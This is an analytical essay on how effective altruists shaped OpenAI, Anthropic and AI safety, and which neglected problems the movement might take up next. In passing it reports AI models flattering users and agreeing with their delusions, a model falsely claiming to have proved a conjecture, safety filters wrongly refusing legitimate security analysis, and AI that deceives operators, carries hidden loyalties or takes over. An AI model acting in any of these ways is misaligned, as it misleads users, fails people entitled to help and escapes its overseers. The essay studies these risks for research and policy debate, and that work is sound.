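Effective altruists helped fund both OpenAI and Anthropic when the two were small. These donors and investors hoped to make AI safer, but critics say they helped start the AI race they feared. Both could be true, because people who work on a dangerous technology to control it usually make it more powerful too.

Three quantities determine what difference effective altruists made, compared with a world in which they had ignored AI: how much their safety work lowered the chance of disaster (s), how many years sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them (t), and how much risk each lost year of preparation adds (r). The early bet helped on balance if

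s > t × r

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety work cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points and that each year lost because AI arrives sooner adds half a point. The movement then reduced the danger overall unless it brought AI forward by four years or more. Nobody has measured either effect or how many years were lost, and the risk added by each lost year probably changes over time. A year lost in 2018, when few people worked on safety and had only weak models to study, may have mattered less than a year lost in 2027.

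People on both sides tend to be selective about what they think would have happened without the movement. Defenders say that rivals would have built large language models anyway, but credit the movement with safety research. Critics do the reverse. The safety work is less likely than the models to have happened without the movement, because companies had strong commercial reasons to build better models and much weaker ones to invite outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour. Some of the safety work would still have happened, though, and developing a technology sooner can add to the danger even if it was certain to arrive eventually.

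### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it was making the grant mainly for the partnership, which would give it a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

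Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was approval as a safety project. The grant was also eight times the $3.75 million that MIRI received in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

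The grant probably mattered more than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the charity later said it had received only about $130 million in donations, and the grant made up more than a fifth of that. At $10 million a year, it covered roughly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. The grant helped OpenAI grow, but OpenAI would very likely have survived without it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and people close to the 2017 deal recall that Altman would not have minded a refusal.

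The effect of the board seat is harder to judge. In early 2018 OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors, and he stayed until 2021. In those years OpenAI created a profit-making arm, took investment from Microsoft and released GPT-3. It also published a charter promising to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first. Nobody has published evidence of a decision that Karnofsky changed. Open Philanthropy may have paid a high price for little influence, or Karnofsky may have had a lot and share responsibility for turning a research charity into a commercial company.

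### Human feedback and scaling laws

*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an August 2026 essay by henryaj, a member of the movement, argues that the bet backfired because effective altruists co-invented the training method that turned language models into useful assistants, discovered the regularities that made huge training runs a safe investment, and then founded a company that joined the race. The essay's historical claims are partly right, and it concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

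The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of, say, a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score, r, so that

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

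"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes training a model to score a simulated robot's behavior, based on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The robot then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons taught one robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify in a formula. Christiano and his colleagues were therefore working on a problem that early writers on AI risk had stressed, which is how to give a machine a goal that is hard to write down.

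Other researchers had trained agents on human ratings since the late 2000s, but the 2017 paper made the method practical for modern systems, and it later proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This supports henryaj's claim that the method was important, but not that it was essential. Google had shown in 2021 that ordinary training on written instructions and answers also makes models much better at following new instructions. Without human feedback, chatbots would probably have arrived a little later or worked less well. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had sped up progress only modestly, and that holding it back would have let hidden abilities build up and surprise people later.

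The regularities are known as scaling laws. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues at OpenAI measured how badly language models of different sizes predicted text. Given enough data and computing power, the error (L) fell steadily as the number of adjustable values in the model (N) rose:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a 2020 paper by ten researchers, showed that a language model's error fell predictably as the model grew. A model ten times as large had about 84% of the error. An investor could therefore estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it. Four of the ten researchers went on to co-found Anthropic.

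A team at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, and several of the OpenAI researchers had no known link to effective altruism, so henryaj exaggerates in saying that a small group of effective altruists worked this out. But OpenAI, unlike Baidu, followed its result with a giant language model. The essay quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which Amodei wanted all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single model while many colleagues doubted that it would work.

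The essay also says it is not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions of dollars training language models, but Google had trained one with 11 billion adjustable values by late 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion by February 2020. GPT-3, released that May, had 175 billion. Other companies were also building larger models, though only about a tenth the size of GPT-3, which suggests that Amodei's group brought large models forward by perhaps a few years at most.

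OpenAI sped up the race again in November 2022 by releasing ChatGPT. Google, which had kept a comparable chatbot from the public, rushed to catch up. Amodei, Kaplan and Christiano had contributed to ChatGPT through their earlier research, but all three had left OpenAI by then, so they did not decide to release it.

### Anthropic and the race

Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after falling out with OpenAI's leaders. They argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models and that a careful leading company could set standards that others would copy. Critics replied that another strong competitor would make all AI companies hurry.

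Early investors disagree about whether Anthropic needed the movement's money. More than 20 venture capital firms turned the company down, according to Anjney Midha, an early investor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and people in effective altruist circles invested first. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, says the founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere but did not want investors who cared mainly about profit. Each man has a reason to prefer his own account, since Midha's makes the early backers look prescient and Tallinn's makes his investment look harmless. Wei Dai declined a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly because owning shares might bias his judgement of the company.

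Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic may have delayed the AI race by a few months, but it gave up the lead.

Anthropic was soon competing for the most capable model. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, reportedly believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, while some employees say this was only a general aim. By late 2026, Anthropic's own models were helping to speed up its research, according to METR's estimate. Probably few of the people who supported Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted slower progress had hoped for this.

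The race now includes China. A Chinese laboratory has released an open model that henryaj describes as nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the price, and henryaj suggests that American companies provoked the race they said they had to win. The essay also describes a hacking attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The company's engineers used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because they could not use leading American models, whose safety filters misclassified their requests as hacking.

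The essay's preferred alternative is the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his work on nuclear chain reactions quiet and urged colleagues to do the same until he feared that Germany was building a bomb. Secrecy had mixed results. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused Szilard's request and published. From 1940, American physicists withheld a finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and German scientists wrongly ruled graphite out. In AI, silence about scaling laws might have gained some time, but Baidu's paper was already public.

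### What the early work achieved

MacAskill's claim that AI safety would be a far smaller field without the early concern is plausible. According to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and many of them depended on this money or had changed careers because of the movement.

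Some kinds of safety research were more likely than others to happen without effective altruism. Companies would have paid people to make chatbots obedient and polite anyway, because customers want that. They had less reason to pay for the work of Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to deceive its operators. Chris Olah's field, the study of what happens inside neural networks, falls in between, since engineers also want to know why their products fail.

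Safety practices at the companies give better evidence of influence. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and 16 companies then promised governments to do the same. The safeguards against biological weapons that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025 resulted from these policies, so the policies did change how companies acted. However, the British government had also pressed companies for such policies in 2023. Anthropic can also rewrite its own policy, and some people in the AI safety community think a revision in February 2026 broke the spirit of the original.

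In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic C+ for safety, the highest grade it gave, and OpenAI C, while Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each got a D. The companies with more staff from the movement did better. But people who care about safety choose employers that care about it too, and the institute shares many of those people's views about what to measure.

The best-known independent evaluator, METR, began inside a research centre that Christiano founded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR has questioned the methods behind a company's risk report, as an independent evaluator should. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such criticism has ever stopped a dangerous release.

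People from the movement have ended up on different sides politically. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators weakened that part, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture. But he doubted that the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, was better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

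### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The movement's influence at OpenAI was most severely tested on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board after Karnofsky left, and Tasha McCauley sat on a board of Effective Ventures.

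The board's decision to fire Altman lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the board.

The directors' motives remain in dispute. Early commentary blamed the movement's fear of AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about safety or the pace of development, and concluded that his conduct did not require it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and described the company's safety procedures inaccurately, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's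 release from Twitter. Sutskever later testified that he had compiled a long memo on Altman's dishonesty, much of it based on material from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors cannot oversee safety if they do not believe the chief executive.

The episode reflects better on the character of people with ties to the movement than FTX does. Leaders who heard in 2018 that Bankman-Fried lied kept working with him, whereas Toner and McCauley took complaints about Altman seriously and acted on them. But they handled the dismissal badly. They gave Microsoft almost no notice, never properly explained their reasons to the staff, and within days approached Dario Amodei about taking over and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, an offer he declined. To employees this looked like a takeover by a rival. The episode left the board with fewer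 people focused on catastrophic risk than before.

The failure undermines the 2017 grant's premise that seats on a charity's board would give control over a company. Employees and Microsoft could undo the directors' most important decision. OpenAI's foundation still has a veto on safety matters under an agreement with state attorneys general, but an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI tried to change that agreement so it could sell shares to the public.

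### The flotation and the charge of dependence

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The estimate assumed that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. The pledges then cover

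7 × 1.8% × 80% ≈ 10% of Anthropic

which would be about $175 billion at the price on the first day of trading. The real figure is lower, because new shares have reduced the founders' stakes. The pledges also have no legal force.

Much of this money may go to the movement's causes, though not all of it will. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities, including some for wild animals, were already courting likely donors.

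On the day of the flotation, the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. The philosopher Émile Torres had made the charge more harshly in September in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warning that the flotation would bring the movement billions.

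The conflict of interest exists even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of charities that might do the reviewing. A charity that hopes for such donations has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently, or to avoid campaigning for a halt to its work. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic. Her accusation is hard to prove, since a funder might refuse because it thinks protests do not work.

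Some organisations have protected themselves from AI companies' financial influence better than others. METR told Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff. Moskovitz and Tuna have donated their Anthropic shares. This removes a personal financial motive, but their grantees still have other donors to please.

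Critics also object to what some people in the movement want from AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that wanting a very powerful AI to control humanity's future is mainstream among effective altruists. Amodei had rejected the idea a week earlier. Williams cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover, but the figure is one critic's guess, and "handover" could mean anything from letting AI run a power grid to giving up all human control. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, fears that utilitarians at AI companies would risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. Shulman and Bostrom warned of something similar in 2020, so the movement has at least discussed the danger in public.

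The blogger Venkatesh Rao has friends in the movement and considers its aims mostly good, but he argues in *EA Safety* (2026) that its members express doubt as percentages inside a model and seldom doubt the model itself. He also argues that a group with so much influence over AI needs outside checks. The OpenAI grant fits the first criticism fairly well. Open Philanthropy carefully weighed the benefits of a partnership, but the larger uncertainty was whether a board seat would give it any real power.

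People in the movement answer that outsiders treat it as more unified than it is. In a report by the news agency AFP, republished by eNCA, Zachary Robinson called it false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, said people can interpret the movement's values differently. That is true, but a movement without a leader cannot set a common rule about taking the industry's money. A better reply is that Anthropic's wealth comes from a real product, so courts are unlikely to claw back gifts as they did after FTX, and that some of it will pay for malaria nets whatever happens with AI.

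### Facts that would settle the dispute

On the present evidence, people with ties to the movement brought powerful AI forward somewhat, probably by months or a few years, and built most of the early safety field. Neither finding shows whether the danger rose or fell. Several facts could narrow the disagreement:

- *Google's plans from 2018 to 2021.* If internal budgets show that Google was about to train a model the size of GPT-3, Amodei's group made little difference to the date. If its managers had refused, the group made a large one.
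- *OpenAI's board minutes.* They would show what Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley changed, and what evidence the directors had against Altman.
- *Anthropic's early fundraising.* Offers that the founders turned down in 2021 would support Tallinn, and a long list of rejections would support Midha. Letters to investors would show what the company promised about advancing the frontier.
- *Delayed or altered releases.* Companies could disclose whether a safety policy or an outside evaluator has ever made them hold back a model they would otherwise have released.

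The largest unknown is whether today's safety methods will work on AI that is more capable than the people supervising it, and even complete records wouldn't settle that. If they do work, losing a few years may have been worth it. If they fail, the movement will have helped bring the danger closer and given companies a way to reassure people about it.

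## What the record predicts about the next neglected problems

In October 2025 William MacAskill proposed a new set of problems for effective altruists. His post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, grew out of a memo for a meeting of people who help run the movement. Some people he knew thought effective altruism could now fade away, since AI safety had become a field of its own. Others wanted to return to global health and animals. MacAskill argued that the movement should make the AGI transition a central mission, keeping its existing causes and adding others, including:

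- *AI character:* what personality and values companies should give their models.
- *AI welfare and rights:* whether AI systems have interests, and whether the law should let them own things or make contracts.
- *AI-enabled coups:* a small group using AI to seize a country.
- *Persuasion and epistemic disruption:* AI that manipulates people or makes it harder to know what is true.
- *Gradual disempowerment:* people losing influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work of the economy and the state, without any single takeover.
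- *Space governance:* who may claim the resources beyond Earth, and when.

He also listed the preservation of democracy, AI tools for better reasoning, and risks of suffering on a vast scale. He wanted about 15% of the movement's people to work mainly outside its established causes for now, and 30% or more later.

MacAskill's main reason was that these problems are neglected. Fellowships lead graduates into AI safety, where some employers offer starting packages of around $1 million a year, including shares. Almost nothing similar exists for work on coups or space. MacAskill wrote that the situation "reminds me a lot of AI takeover risk or biorisk circa 2014". If he is right, the movement's early bet on AI is a reason to back the problems on his new list too.

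### Strange ideas "without contrarianism"

MacAskill thinks effective altruists are well suited to these problems because they will consider odd ideas without getting attached to them. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026) calls this an "appetite for weirdness without contrarianism". A contrarian can win followers with unusual views whether or not they are true, but someone trying to do good has a reason to drop a false view, because acting on it wastes money and work.

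MacAskill gave an example of such restraint in the interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Forethought, had argued that fairly selfish people might one day spend most of their wealth on a shared good. He reasoned that in a large enough universe, each person has a huge number of near-copies facing the same choice, so anyone who picks the shared good has evidence that the copies will pick it too. MacAskill found this exciting but said he would not rely on it even if he could find no flaw, because it depends on controversial guesses about the cosmos and about how future people will make decisions.

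People with good motives correct a false belief only if something shows them that it is false. Wei Dai, who replied to MacAskill's post, traced his self-doubt to his early work in cryptography, where somebody would soon find a flaw in a scheme he had thought secure. Few of the new problems give such quick feedback. Sincere people also become attached to their ideas, as Yudkowsky did to his early forecasts about nanotechnology.

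### What readers objected to

Dai mainly objected that some of these problems may have no solution in the time available. Protecting AI welfare may require an understanding of consciousness, and defending people against manipulation may require settling how philosophy makes progress. Advanced AI may also favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. Dai therefore wanted a pause in AI development, perhaps for decades. He feared that a new movement would give people jobs and status that depended on having solutions, and that they would then resist evidence that only a pause would work.

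MacAskill replied that he favoured slowing down once AI can do AI research, but that short delays bring most of the benefit. He thought that stretching the most dangerous period from six months to a year was worth at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two. Dai answered that this changes if several problems must all be solved. He offered a formula that can stand for the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years:

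f(x) = 1 − 1 ÷ 2^(1 + x/10)

With no pause, the chance of solving one problem is 50%. A ten-year pause raises it to 75% and a twenty-year pause to 87.5%, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If four such problems must all be solved, the chance is raised to the fourth power. It is then 6% with no pause, 32% with ten years and 59% with twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

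Which of them is right depends on whether partial success counts. Having fewer coups would be better even if nobody ever understands consciousness, so MacAskill's view fits coups fairly well. Dai's warning about jobs and status holds on either view.

A commenter called cb doubted that these fields were a good place for more people. They have few mentors and little feedback, so newcomers could easily do nothing useful or push a young field in a bad direction. The commenter also thought effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, and suspected motivated reasoning in an argument that started partly from the movement's need for a new purpose. MacAskill had given the movement's intellectual drift as one of his main reasons, which explains why the movement would want new problems but isn't evidence that these ones matter.

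Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, had a different worry about newcomers. Effective altruists tend to think about individuals and outcomes, while some of these problems concern cultures and institutions. Raymond D would probably choose not to double the number of people in these fields if the newcomers all leaned towards thinking about individuals and outcomes.

Other readers thought the list depended on avoiding an AI takeover first. RobertM, who works at Lightcone, expected superintelligent AI to take control of the future from humans, for good or ill, which would make most of the other problems irrelevant. A commenter on *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a longer paper behind the list, had made a similar point and called for a global moratorium. Toby Ord showed that the other problems can still matter when the risk of takeover is high. If there is a 90% chance that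 AI takes over, and a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value even if it doesn't, the chance of a very good future is 1%. Eliminating either risk raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. Ord's calculation assumes that people can still affect what happens after superintelligence arrives, which RobertM doubts.

One reader also pointed out that AI ethicists outside the movement had already worked on some of these subjects, including AI's effects on democracy. MacAskill's proposal is therefore partly a bet that effective altruists can add something to existing fields.

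### Four skills

Spotting the next neglected problem takes at least four skills, and the movement's history says much more about some of them than others.

Effective altruists' record is strongest at noticing problems. Their clearest success was with AI, which almost nobody had the job of studying. AI rights are in a similar position today. But other problems already have specialists: political scientists study coups, psychologists study persuasion, and lawyers have argued about space since before the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Specialists also got to pandemics first, and effective altruists mostly repeated good warnings.

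The movement deserves less credit for its timing. Its forecasters expected AI progress sooner than most superforecasters did, but still too late, while Yudkowsky had once expected it far too soon. An error of a few years now matters more than it did in 2014. MacAskill estimated that a typical student member is 20 and needs about three years of preparation, so a student recruited in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who had previously given later dates, said that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. MacAskill concluded that students should prepare for problems that will still matter after the first dangerous period, which is sensible if people still have some control by then.

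*Choosing remedies* has gone less well. Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board did not secure lasting control, and the campaign for challenge trials did not speed up the first COVID-19 vaccines. Remedies for the new problems are also hard to choose. MacAskill has sketched how a coalition of democracies might build superintelligence together. He considers this safer than one country building it alone, but he told 80,000 Hours that it is in "huge tension" with his fear of concentrated power.

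*Judging people and institutions* is the weakest part of the record, and Tyler Cowen's objection after FTX was about this. It also matters more for the new list than for the old one, because preventing a coup requires deciding which officials, executives and auditors to trust with powerful AI, and choosing an AI's character requires deciding who gets to write it. One of MacAskill's readers found it shocking that the movement paid so little attention to choosing leaders, and asked, "Why can't we be more effective in who we trust?" That question belongs on the list as much as space governance does.

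### What a flag from the movement is worth

In an example with invented figures, 10% of fringe problems deserve priority, and effective altruists flag 60% of those and 15% of the rest. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, so a flagged problem has about a 31% chance of deserving priority.

In the same calculation with 1,000 problems, the movement flags 60 of the 100 that deserve priority and 135 of the 900 that don't, so 60 of its 195 flags are right. It misses the other 40 important problems, so about 5% of the 805 problems it doesn't flag deserve priority, and the lack of a flag doesn't prove that a problem is unimportant.

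Suppose the 15% came from people's memories, and they had forgotten half of the false alarms. The true rate would then be 30%, the ratio would fall to 2, and the movement would flag 270 unimportant problems along with the 60 important ones. The chance that a flagged problem deserves priority would drop to about 18%.

Nobody knows whether the real ratio is 4, 2 or something else, and a few successes are not enough to determine it. The ratio depends on how often the movement flags problems that do not deserve priority, and a list of successes leaves those out. The successes are also related, which makes them weaker evidence. If the movement had flagged three problems and been right about each independently, that record would be about five times as likely at a 31% success rate as at an 18% rate ((0.31 ÷ 0.18)^3 ≈ 5). But if all three successes came from one argument about existential risk, they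 count roughly as one, and the record is only 1.7 times as likely at the higher rate.

Even an 18% chance that a problem will prove important can justify an initial inquiry. If each inquiry costs $1 million, eleven would find two important problems on average, at $5.5 million each. That is less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. The same odds would not justify spending $100 million on each problem before anyone had studied it, or asking hundreds of students to build careers around it.

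This reasoning depends on inquiries that can reach a negative answer. A study of AI rights might never produce a clear answer, and people who start an institute to study a danger seldom announce that the danger is small. Donors could address this by agreeing beforehand on what result would end the funding. A lack of applicants is an obstacle as well as a lack of money. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, commented on MacAskill's post that the team there was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for.

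### Mirror bacteria

Most of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so such a bacterium might get past many defences in people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, which describes the accompanying 300-page technical report, McCarty and Moorhouse wrote that mirror organisms might spread across the world and drive vulnerable species to extinction. Two of the scientists behind the warning recall in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they warned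 against.

*Wired* published an article about the possible dangers of mirror-image cells in 2010, before effective altruism had a name, so the idea did not originate in the movement. Most of the *Science* paper's 38 authors were working biologists, and two were Nobel laureates. People with ties to the movement also took part. Tom Inglesby, a co-author, directs the Johns Hopkins center that Open Philanthropy had long supported, and Coefficient Giving now funds work on the problem. Fin Moorhouse, who works with MacAskill at Forethought, helped explain the report to the public. A dated account of who persuaded whom before 2024 would show how to divide the credit. If funders went looking for neglected biological dangers and brought the biologists together, the movement deserves a good share. If biologists brought the worry to the funders, the movement contributed by listening and providing money,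 much as it did with pandemics.

Other institutions took up the warning about mirror life much faster than they had taken up AI risk. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported it to a wide audience, and *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester and in Singapore. The warning had an advantage over Yudkowsky's warnings about AI because it came from people who could have built mirror bacteria themselves.

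Whether the danger is real remains unknown, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Estimates of when one could exist are also rough. Scientists writing for Think Global Health say it could happen within 10 to 30 years. The J. Craig Venter Institute's press release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) says it is at least a decade away, and The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* says likely decades. If scientists agree never to build one, the warning will have worked, but nobody will be able to confirm that the danger was real. Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, for instance by checking how human immune cells respond to single mirror-image molecules.

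### AI-enabled coups

People trying to seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom might refuse to help. AI that does their work could remove that check. Human Rights Watch made part of this argument in 2012, when it warned that autonomous weapons would let dictators attack their own people without fearing that troops would disobey.

In April 2025 Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought published a long report on how a few people might use advanced AI to take power. They also warned that someone could secretly train a widely used model to be loyal to one person, a danger specific to AI. MacAskill has suggested some inexpensive remedies, such as requiring AI systems to obey the law and having auditors check them for hidden loyalties.

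By late 2026 the clearest signs of uptake still came from organizations close to effective altruism. In a footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill welcomed the addition of AI-enabled coups to the reading list of a course by BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Early in 2026 the US government also had a dispute with Anthropic over military uses that Claude would not assist with. The dispute was not about coups, but it brought the question of who controls an AI's refusals into ordinary politics.

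Nobody has yet taken over a country with AI. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but it remains theoretical and has had much less outside scrutiny than the argument about mirror bacteria. Scholars of coups could improve the argument with little effort, because they know how past plots failed and could identify which failures depended on someone refusing to obey.

### AI character and AI rights

MacAskill compares choosing an AI's character to choosing the personality of the entire world's workforce. Models already advise millions of people about politics, ethics and their private lives, and a handful of employees decide how they do it. He thinks character matters most in rare, high-stakes situations, such as a constitutional crisis, and through small everyday effects that add up. If someone asks for advice about a moral dilemma, the model can call it a matter of personal opinion, refuse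 to discuss it, or help the person think it through. Customers may not mind which it does, so companies have more freedom to choose than one might expect in a competitive market.

Companies were designing personalities for chatbots long before MacAskill's post. Microsoft gave one to its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce in 2014, OpenAI published rules for its models' behaviour in May 2024, and Anthropic described its work on Claude's character the next month. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic and OpenAI had character teams and that Google DeepMind, when he last heard, did not. AI character in general is therefore no longer neglected, and people close to the movement did some of the early work. MacAskill's more useful claim is the narrower one that almost nobody has studied how characters hold up when many AI systems deal with one another over long periods.

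The modest version of this concern, that a model's manner can do serious harm, has already proved correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with their delusions. MacAskill also mentions a depressed teenager whose suicidal thoughts ChatGPT seemed to reinforce. The boy's parents sued OpenAI that August. These cases do not test MacAskill's larger claim that today's choices may set a precedent for superintelligence.

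MacAskill has also made a forecast that others can check in early 2031. In February 2026 he said that AI rights and wellbeing would be "really quite mainstream concerns in five years' time". Some of that has already happened. American state legislators have debated bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, and the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that AI systems should be able to make contracts. But MacAskill did not say what would count as mainstream, so he could claim success if one large party adopted the cause, or if most people had merely heard of it and disliked it, though neither result would show that any AI system has interests for rights to protect.

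### What has changed since 2014

The early record is a worse guide to the next neglected problems now that AI attracts so much attention. In 2014 a person could add a lot just by taking the subject seriously. Today companies, governments and universities employ people to look for problems with AI, so any problem they overlook must be odder, harder or less rewarding than the rest. Effective altruists may still be better than others at tolerating oddness, but they have no similar record of outperforming large numbers of professionals who are searching the same field.

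Many of the movement's donors and prospective donors also hold shares in AI companies. These holdings make exploration easier to fund, and MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations. They also make the movement's record a weaker guide to its next choices, because early supporters of work on AI risk had little to gain from their conclusion. Donors with AI shares have a reason to prefer problems that companies can work on while they keep building, such as AI character and AI welfare, over a pause. In an April 2026 comment on MacAskill's post, Michael Dickens asked why preparing for a pause did not rank at least as high as the top causes on the list.

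MacAskill answered a similar question in February. He thinks that halting new training now would let less careful companies catch up while everyone stockpiled chips, and that the time to slow down is when AI begins to automate AI research. He supports preparing for that moment, for instance by tracking where the chips are. His argument may well be right, but it also suits the industry, so people without shares in AI companies should check it.

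AI systems can now help people look for neglected problems. MacAskill spent $1,000 on ChatGPT in one month while working on a theory of population ethics. When he asked for objections to a view, the model would produce about 20, most of them worthless and one very good. It also gave a co-author a false report that it had proved a difficult conjecture. MacAskill said its answers to broad questions of strategy often read like a management consultant's advice or a high-school essay. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially in mathematics. Dai worries that, on questions without clear answers, they may learn to win people's approval faster than they learn to be right.

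If AI models do much of the searching for neglected problems, the movement's past will be a worse guide to its future. The results will depend less on the habits of the people who noticed AI risk in the 2000s, and anyone can use the same models. People who ask the same few models the same question will also tend to find the same problems and miss the same ones. But AI could make the old record far more informative. A model could read every post in the archives of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and list each warning, including forgotten ones. Researchers could then estimate the rate of false alarms from that list instead of guessing it.

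### A register of predictions

Effective altruists could test their claim to foresight by keeping a public register of the problems they flag. Each entry would include a date, a named author, a probability and a deadline. It would also cite any earlier work by outsiders and disclose what the author stands to gain. Nobody could delete an entry. Specialists and superforecasters would answer the same questions before the result was known, and people outside the movement would score the forecasts.

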